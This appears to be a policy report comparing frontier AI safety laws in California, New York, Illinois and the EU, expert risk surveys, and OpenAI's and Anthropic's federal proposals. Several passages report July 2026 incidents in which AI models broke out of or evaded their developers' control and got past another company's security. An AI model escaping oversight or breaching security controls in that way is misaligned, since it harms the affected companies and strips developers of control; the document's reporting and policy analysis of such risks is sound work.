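The private-sector averages in the survey are all exact multiples of one-twelfth, so this comparison probably relies on about a dozen private-sector respondents. Some of them may have worked for companies that use AI but don't develop it. The comparison is weak evidence about frontier developers, but it suggests that a survey's result can depend on how many people from industry take part.

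The survey cannot show a consensus in favor of thresholds, because it had no question on whether they are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they are. Experts who doubt the whole approach could still agree that any threshold should be verifiable.

### How large experts think the risk is

Saeri and colleagues ran the largest of these studies in late 2025, in a project led from MIT. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, TechTarget reports, and rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, far above the threshold in California's law.

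The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies carry on as they are. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and cyber offence, and 16.6% for competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

The experts also gave estimates for a world with "pragmatic mitigations", which MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* defines as pragmatic and cost-effective efforts by organizations and governments. Their estimates for five risks stayed above 10%. One was dangerous capabilities and another was weapons and cyberattacks, and both largely overlap with the risks that the frontier AI laws cover. The other three were power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

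This is discouraging when read with the RAND study. The RAND panel saw the most promise in mild measures, but the MIT-led panel thought that moderate efforts would leave a serious chance of catastrophe. If both are roughly right, the measures that are easiest to adopt will not be enough. The panels may have had different measures in mind, though, since "pragmatic" could include a fairly strict law.

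The percentages are less reliable than they look. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief and acknowledge that some experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. A loss of $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of America's yearly output, so an expert could call mass unemployment catastrophic without expecting anyone to die. Experts who volunteer for three rounds of questions about AI risk may also be more worried about it than their colleagues.

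The study is better evidence that experts agree on who should act. They assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public most vulnerable. But they did not rate specific policies, and two experts who both see a 20% chance of catastrophe could still disagree about whether audits, liability or a pause would lower it.

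### Whether the pessimism about Washington has held up

The RAND panel thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risk within five to ten years (by 2030 to 2035). The panel has been right so far, though less than two years have passed. CSIS lists the main federal steps up to March 2026 as an AI Action Plan, an executive order on a national policy framework, and recommendations to Congress. All were part of a strategy to remove obstacles to AI development.

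The states were busier, with over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, almost 150 of which became law, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). Those totals include bills on deepfakes and biased decision-making, so the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are much better evidence of which measures on catastrophic risk could pass. Romanosky and colleagues say that progress may depend on the states, but they published this in March 2026, six months after California passed SB 53, so it deserves little credit as a forecast.

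Federal measures since then have mostly been voluntary, as the panel would have expected. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the White House had a review framework that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. TechTarget points out that the executive order on early access came about only because of a cybersecurity scare, which followed reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed.

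The RAND panel gave its last answers about 17 months before the break-ins of July 2026. Since then, six companies have pledged independent audits in the White House accord, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI has said it would accept a legal duty to submit its models for testing. A panel convened today would probably consider mandatory testing more feasible, so the RAND panel's low rating for mandatory audits may be out of date.

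The forecast about federal law seems more likely to be right. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Unless he changes his mind or Congress overrides him, a comprehensive law will have to wait until he leaves office in January 2029, about a year before the shorter of the panel's two forecast periods ends.

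## Disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Experts largely agree about disclosure, even when they disagree about audits, and it is the measure legislatures have been most willing to mandate. California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the European Union's rules go further. A much tougher California bill that failed in 2024 shaped the state laws.

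### SB 1047 and the veto

That bill was SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to an analysis of its successor by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm before training a model. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm. The bill would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable.

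The bill would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which is close to a power to block a model, though a judge would have made the decision. It was not a licensing system, because no official had to approve a model in advance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, according to LegiPlex, a legislative database.

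If a model killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026). Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it, an unusual step with a state bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

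Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He accepted that the state had a role, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might well have to act alone.

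Newsom's objection about large models was probably not decisive, because the law he signed a year later has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold. Business groups pointed this out at the time, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The two bills differed most in how much they required developers to do, which probably mattered more to the governor than which models the law covered.

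### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, while outsiders get the means to check. Wiener then wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

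| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | The company publishes a framework of its own design and must follow it |
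| Release | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a public report on the model |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Updating the coverage | A state board makes regulations | A state department makes recommendations |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

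The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, lists ten subjects that a framework has to address. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above them, the security of unreleased models, and the risks from using a model inside the company. The law does not set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. A company could satisfy the law with a quite permissive framework, as long as it describes its approach to all ten subjects.

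The strongest clause in California's law requires a company to follow its own framework. Frontier developers had been publishing such frameworks voluntarily since 2023 and could ignore them without legal consequences. A company that breaks its framework now violates state law, and the attorney general can sue. The company may rewrite its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside involvement. About every three months, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

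SB 53 was stronger until about a week before it passed. The Assembly committee lists amendments from early September 2025 that responded to opponents' concerns:

- Independent audits, which were to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
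- The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- Assessments of the risks from internal use no longer had to be public.
- Some kinds of critical safety incident now counted only if they caused actual harm.

One change made the law stricter by lowering the threshold for catastrophe from more than 100 deaths, the figure in an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. All the other changes moved the law toward the industry's position, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

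### Which companies changed position

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and noted that the new requirements would formalize what it and many of its competitors already did. This helps explain why the bill was easier to accept, since those companies would have to change little. Anthropic argued that the law could constrain them more later. As competition gets harder, companies have more reason to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and a common legal duty stops any of them from gaining an advantage by doing so.

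OpenAI shifted its position further than Anthropic, though later. In August 2025, its head of global affairs asked Newsom in a letter to treat companies that followed federal or international safety frameworks as complying with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Introducing the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted, since SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

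The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. OpenAI has since backed the New York and Illinois laws, and in August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask California to make SB 53 stricter. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the request but found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny".

The trade associations still opposed SB 53, the mildest binding measure on the list, after the cuts of September 2025. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted further amendments, including 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They complained that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error. Shen and Lim also found, in *Landmark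 laws for AI transparency*, that AI companies were divided over the law after it passed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California passed SB 53, and the New York bill was tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026.

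New York's original RAISE Act applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version uses California's coverage test instead. The two states now require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum penalties were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq, and Hochul announced that they would fall to $1 million and $3 million.

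New York kept two provisions that California lacks. Developers must disclose an incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. The office may turn out to be more important than the shorter deadline, because it can fill in at least some of the details of what developers disclose. In California, the legislature has to pass a new law to change those requirements.

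Illinois passed the strictest of the three state laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the law's annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so it was not a reaction to that incident.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
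|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | As in California | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Employees | Employees |
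| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and Illinois both shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois reports go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The law firm Latham & Watkins confirms the state's penalties and says only the attorney general can enforce them.

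The table simplifies whistleblower protection most. California's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' view that late amendments narrowed eligibility too far. New York's coverage is less certain. The California committee described the 2025 version of the RAISE Act as protecting contractors as well as employees, but AI Law Wiki, a weaker source than the statute, lists only employees under the amended act.

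The Illinois audit examines the company, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, although some press reports describe it as a safety audit of AI models. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and must judge whether the company substantially complies with the act and has adequate internal controls. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass, though the audit should be better at catching one that ignores a good framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and people in other states can read them too.

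Lawmakers of both parties accepted these laws. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site, gives the Illinois votes as 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, and AI Law Wiki reports that New York's Senate passed the amendments 58–1. Disclosure therefore has bipartisan consensus at the strongest level of acceptance, at least in three Democratic-led states. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws are in effect a national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere. CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus on published frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Congress could still override all three state laws with a federal one.

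### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The act says little about how developers should do this, so the EU worked out the details with the companies in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act.

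Independent experts wrote the code, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments commented on successive drafts. The model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained that these workshops gave the developers privileged access. The companies also had plenty of influence in California, through amendments late in the session, but the European process at least let their critics respond to them on each draft.

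The code's safety and security chapter is stricter than SB 53 in several respects. A company must decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is below that level. The company makes this judgment itself, but must send its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

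The code also defines serious incidents more broadly. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A breach can count even if nobody is hurt, so an event like the one at Hugging Face would be more likely to qualify than in California. However, the European public learns less than the Californian public because most of the documents go only to the AI Office.

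Most frontier developers signed the code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Google signed but warned that the act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

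These signatures are better evidence of consensus than the American laws in one way. SB 53 applies to companies whether or not they support it, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI chose to sign a text that restricts the release of models. xAI's signature is particularly strong evidence because it signed only the safety chapter. The choice was not entirely free, though, because the AI Act also binds companies that don't sign, including Meta, and they have to show in some other way that they comply. Signing was probably the easier option for most of the companies that did.

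The act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2, 2026, and models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, a blocking authority that American states lack. As of early December 2026, the Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too soon to tell whether it will use them firmly.

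### The first year in California

California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026, so most of the evidence on how compulsory disclosure works in America comes from there. That evidence is thin because incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized report on incidents until January 2027. Until then, the public depends largely on what companies choose to reveal and what outsiders notice.

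In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, claiming that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, which calls for special safeguards against deception, sabotage and hidden capabilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

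The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, and SB 53 does not penalize vagueness. A regulator with the power to demand clearer wording could fix this, but California has no such regulator. But the Midas Project could make its accusation only because the framework and the model's safety report were both public. Before SB 53, the same facts would have embarrassed OpenAI but would not in themselves have been a possible violation of a frontier AI law.

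The July break-ins were the most important safety failure of SB 53's first year, but the law did not cover them. Pho reports that California officials decided the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. According to The Next Web, none of the breakouts disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered the law. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt, and no one was. That restriction appears to come from the September 2025 amendments, which limited certain kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm.

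Wiener has said that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. He has a fair case on this point, because that bill's definition of a safety incident covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the risk had increased, but the absence of casualties would not have settled the matter.

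The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois don't solve this problem by themselves, because they apply only to events that count as incidents. State attorneys general turned to older laws instead. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* cites consumer protection and data privacy statutes that OpenAI may have broken.

A longer assessment came in November from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes SB 53 as a critical first step and identifies three gaps:

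- California needs more capacity to evaluate models and check what companies claim about them.
- The government does not yet receive enough information about serious incidents.
- The state has no adequate answer to recursive self-improvement.

The report adds that much depends on how California carries out the law, including how much detail it expects in a framework and how officials sort the incident reports they receive. Its writers know the subject well but are not detached from it. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose advice SB 53 follows, and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Because they are so close to the law, their criticism of it deserves more weight than their praise.

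### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics of SB 53 argue that a company can obey it and still release a dangerous model. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while the law provides only a "disclosure of intentions". Suppose a company finds that its new model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 requires the company to assess the risk under its framework and publish a summary, but does not prevent release if the framework permits it. If the framework forbids release, the company can change the framework and has 30 days to tell the public.

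Removing audits makes this worse, because outsiders have few ways to check whether a summary is accurate. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* judged that enforcement had become more "trust" than "verify", since it now depends on whistleblowers and incident reports. Both have turned out to be narrow in scope. The $1 million penalty is also small. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, and far less for OpenAI or Google. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must report incidents too, but the statute sets no civil penalty if they don't.

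Defenders reply that the alternative is to write detailed rules for a technology nobody understands well enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A 2024 law that specified particular tests might by now require the wrong ones. The Carnegie writers also argue that lawmakers risk entrenching bad policies if they act early and being too late if they wait, so a law that produces evidence about the risks helps them choose better later.

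Brookings argues that the yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports provide continuing oversight, and that SB 53 turns the debate about catastrophic risk into a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The first claim is reasonable, but the second overstates what the law does. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its introductory findings, and its penalties apply to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework. A developer that carelessly causes a disaster while following its framework might well be liable under ordinary negligence law, but SB 53 does not add a duty of care.

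The defenders' best argument concerns evidence, and the first year was disappointing in that respect. The state had no right to an incident report about July's break-ins, and the public learned of them because Hugging Face and the developers came forward. The state may have learned something about the underlying risks from OpenAI's confidential summaries, since frameworks have to cover models that evade oversight inside the company. Any such information did not reach voters or most legislators. A disclosure law that does not require a report of a real escape from a developer's control needs repair, even if its defenders are right about the limits of stricter rules.

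Support for that change is unusually broad. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of attacks by AI agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require monitoring for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security controls to reach confidential information. Wiener and the Carnegie writers also consider the current rules too narrow.

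One objection is that OpenAI would benefit from the extra cost to its competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an executive who doubts that smaller companies could absorb that cost as easily. OpenAI says the new safeguards are expensive and delay its research. This is a good reason to apply the heavier monitoring duties only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold, but a much weaker reason to leave the definition of an incident as it is, because reporting a break-in costs very little compared with preventing one.

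## The rival proposals of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI asked California for less in August than it had already proposed for federal law. It published its federal blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, 2026. Anthropic followed on June 10 with its Advanced AI Framework and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The White House had just issued an executive order that relied on voluntary testing of new models. Both companies wanted Congress to make testing compulsory, but they disagreed about what the government should be allowed to do with the results.

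In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted Trump's order to go further and require testing in four areas of risk, and that he thought more aggressive regulation might be necessary later.

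### What the two companies would accept

Both proposals build on the state laws and go beyond California's SB 53, most clearly by requiring outside evaluation.

| Subject | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large frontier developers, with no figures | Over 10²⁵ operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |
| Public documents | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework, a report on each major model, and a risk report every six months |
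| Incident reports | For deployed models, with no deadline | Within 15 days |
| Outside evaluation | Yearly compliance audit, periodic technical assessments, and a CAISI evaluation before release | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review |
| Start of evaluation | CAISI's part begins once it has the capacity | Within six months of the law |
| Security | Unreleased models | The whole development environment, with regular break-in tests |
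| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Fines that rise with worldwide revenue and repeated violations |
| State laws on frontier safety | A federal law replaces them | A federal law replaces them only if it is at least as strong as the framework |
| A model that fails | CAISI recommends changes | The government can block or deter its release |

Both companies endorse enforceable duties, but OpenAI's are hard to assess because its blueprint leaves important details open. Fatima Faisal Khan, who annotated the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that it never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. The blueprint also sets no threshold for coverage, so nobody can tell whether the rules would exempt small companies or burden them just as they reach the frontier. Anthropic's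 proposal sets a computing threshold at a tenth of California's, but its financial test would exclude most start-ups.

The companies also differ on how much outsiders could check. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer writes its own safety framework and transparency reports, and removes whatever it considers a trade secret or a security risk. The yearly audit tests whether the developer follows its framework, but Khan points out that this would not show whether the published report is complete. Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would receive an unredacted copy and say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagrees with the developer's main claims. The public version would need enough detail for a reader to reach a similar conclusion about the overall risk. This standard is demanding, and a company could argue for years over whether it had met it.

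Neither reporting duty would clearly have covered the break-ins of July 2026. Anthropic's proposal has the same injury requirement that excluded the break-ins from California's law. OpenAI's covers only deployed models, not models still in testing. Both proposals predate the break-ins. OpenAI's August request to California would close the gap in its own proposal.

### Who pays the evaluators

Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would hire their own auditors. Khan points out that this gives auditors a reason to please the companies that pay them, and suggests rotating auditors or having someone else select them. The blueprint does more to ensure competence than independence, because CAISI would certify the organizations that carry out the separate technical assessments.

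Khan also asks whether private evaluators are necessary. Governments normally certify private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might be able to start sooner, and they would find it easier to stay independent and to get the classified information on weapons that some tests need. Hiring them would be difficult, because most people who can test these models work for the companies that build them, for much higher pay than the government offers.

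Anthropic recognizes the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the evaluator that will demand the least. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, that evaluators could be paid from public money or a common industry fund, and that a government agency could eventually take over the evaluations. These are good ideas, but Anthropic offers most of them as options. Its firm requirements are that the evaluator has no financial interest in the developer and that the reviewers have no major conflicts of interest.

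### When federal law should replace state law

Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism," states try out frontier safety laws, Congress adopts the common elements, and the federal law then replaces the state ones. States would keep their powers over matters such as child protection and electricity. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents the California, New York and Illinois laws as progress toward such a national standard. OpenAI can therefore sincerely support a state law and also want Congress to replace it.

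Anthropic proposed that Congress should pre-empt state AI laws only if the federal law meets or exceeds the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, the federal law should displace only state rules on the specific functions it takes over, and a company that complied with it could still be sued under state law. Trump had asked Congress for a law that would supersede state rules on AI (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*), so Anthropic was disagreeing with the president as well as with OpenAI. OpenAI's blueprint as written would not meet Anthropic's condition, because it would give the government no way to stop a dangerous release.

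### What happens when a model fails

Suppose CAISI tests a new model and finds that it would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, despite its safeguards. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer has to publish the findings and its response, but it can still release the model. The developer would risk bad publicity and, if people were hurt, lawsuits. Federal agencies could not use a model that had skipped a recognized evaluation, which is a real commercial penalty, but the plan contains no similar rule for a model that was evaluated and did badly.

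Khan thinks this combination is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a disaster. Letting developers go ahead when CAISI misses its deadline weakens it further, because developers would be most likely to avoid the requirement when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. Khan also accepts a legitimate reason for OpenAI's design, which is that it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

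Anthropic would let an agency act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

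The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases it could have the developer restrict a model that is already in use. This power is more practical than it may look because the first three violations are procedural. If a company gave its evaluator only two days and a locked-down copy of the model, the agency could act without having to prove a claim about virology.

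But Anthropic left the strength of this power open, so a senator could use its framework to write a bill with either a powerful regulator or a fairly weak one. The framework lists safeguards against government overreach that Congress could add, including requiring the agency to sue to get any remedy and barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. In its summary of the framework, Anthropic says the government should be able to "block or deter" dangerous releases, and a law that only imposed large fines would arguably deter them.

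### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had given to a few congressional offices. The draft showed which options Anthropic had chosen. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its terms.

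| Subject | Framework (June) | Draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophic harm, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who can block it | An agency, either directly or through a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
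| Evaluators' qualifications | Standards, ratings or licensing | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Evaluators' pay | Possibly public money or a common fund | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Updating the rules | An agency reviews each year which developers the law covers | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
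| State laws | A federal law as strong as the framework may replace some of them | The bill replaces those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, but Commerce would still have to make its own case in court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

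The most important new word in the draft is "imminent". The June framework required only a significant risk. Anthropic took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California, which uses them to define the risks a company has to plan for. The draft uses them to define when a judge may stop a model, which is a much harder test to meet. If an evaluator found that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the risk would certainly be foreseeable, but a company's lawyers could still say that it was not imminent because nobody had identified an amateur who was trying to make one.

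The draft would also displace much of the state law that companies have been preparing for. It would replace the qualified auditors that Illinois requires with evaluators who vouch for themselves, though these evaluators would examine the models as well as the company.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates, who had mostly counted Anthropic as an ally, reacted angrily. Many preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that the judge would have to weigh the harm from blocking a model but had no instruction to weigh the harm from leaving it on the market.

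Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. Stanciuc reports that it bars every other agency and official from suspending one, and Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. If that reading is right, the draft would take away existing powers and add a new one that officials could rarely use. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, objected that the draft provides no way to update the rules. With the state laws gone and Commerce unable to set standards, only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

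Hashim does praise the draft's security provisions, and says it covers containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

At first Anthropic defended the whole bill. A spokesperson said that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Politico's report as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That is true only in that the framework's list of options included a court petition. The self-certified evaluators and the ban on new standards are hard to find in the framework.

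Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a more careful answer a few days later, which appears in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the draft as a partial translation of the framework for offices that had asked what it would look like as a bill, and replied to the main criticisms:

- **Pre-emption:** the wording was "not precise enough", and Anthropic would revise it to match the framework. States would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down.
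- **Blocking:** the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but the standard of proof should not be so high that the government never uses the power. The bill would leave national security powers and export controls in place.
- **Thresholds:** they came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.

The promise on pre-emption is the only firm one. On the other two points, Anthropic offered to keep talking.

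The reply on blocking compares the court procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, answers that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, while some AI failures may be irreversible. The government should therefore be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. Mowshowitz adds that workplace law already allows something close to this, because a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

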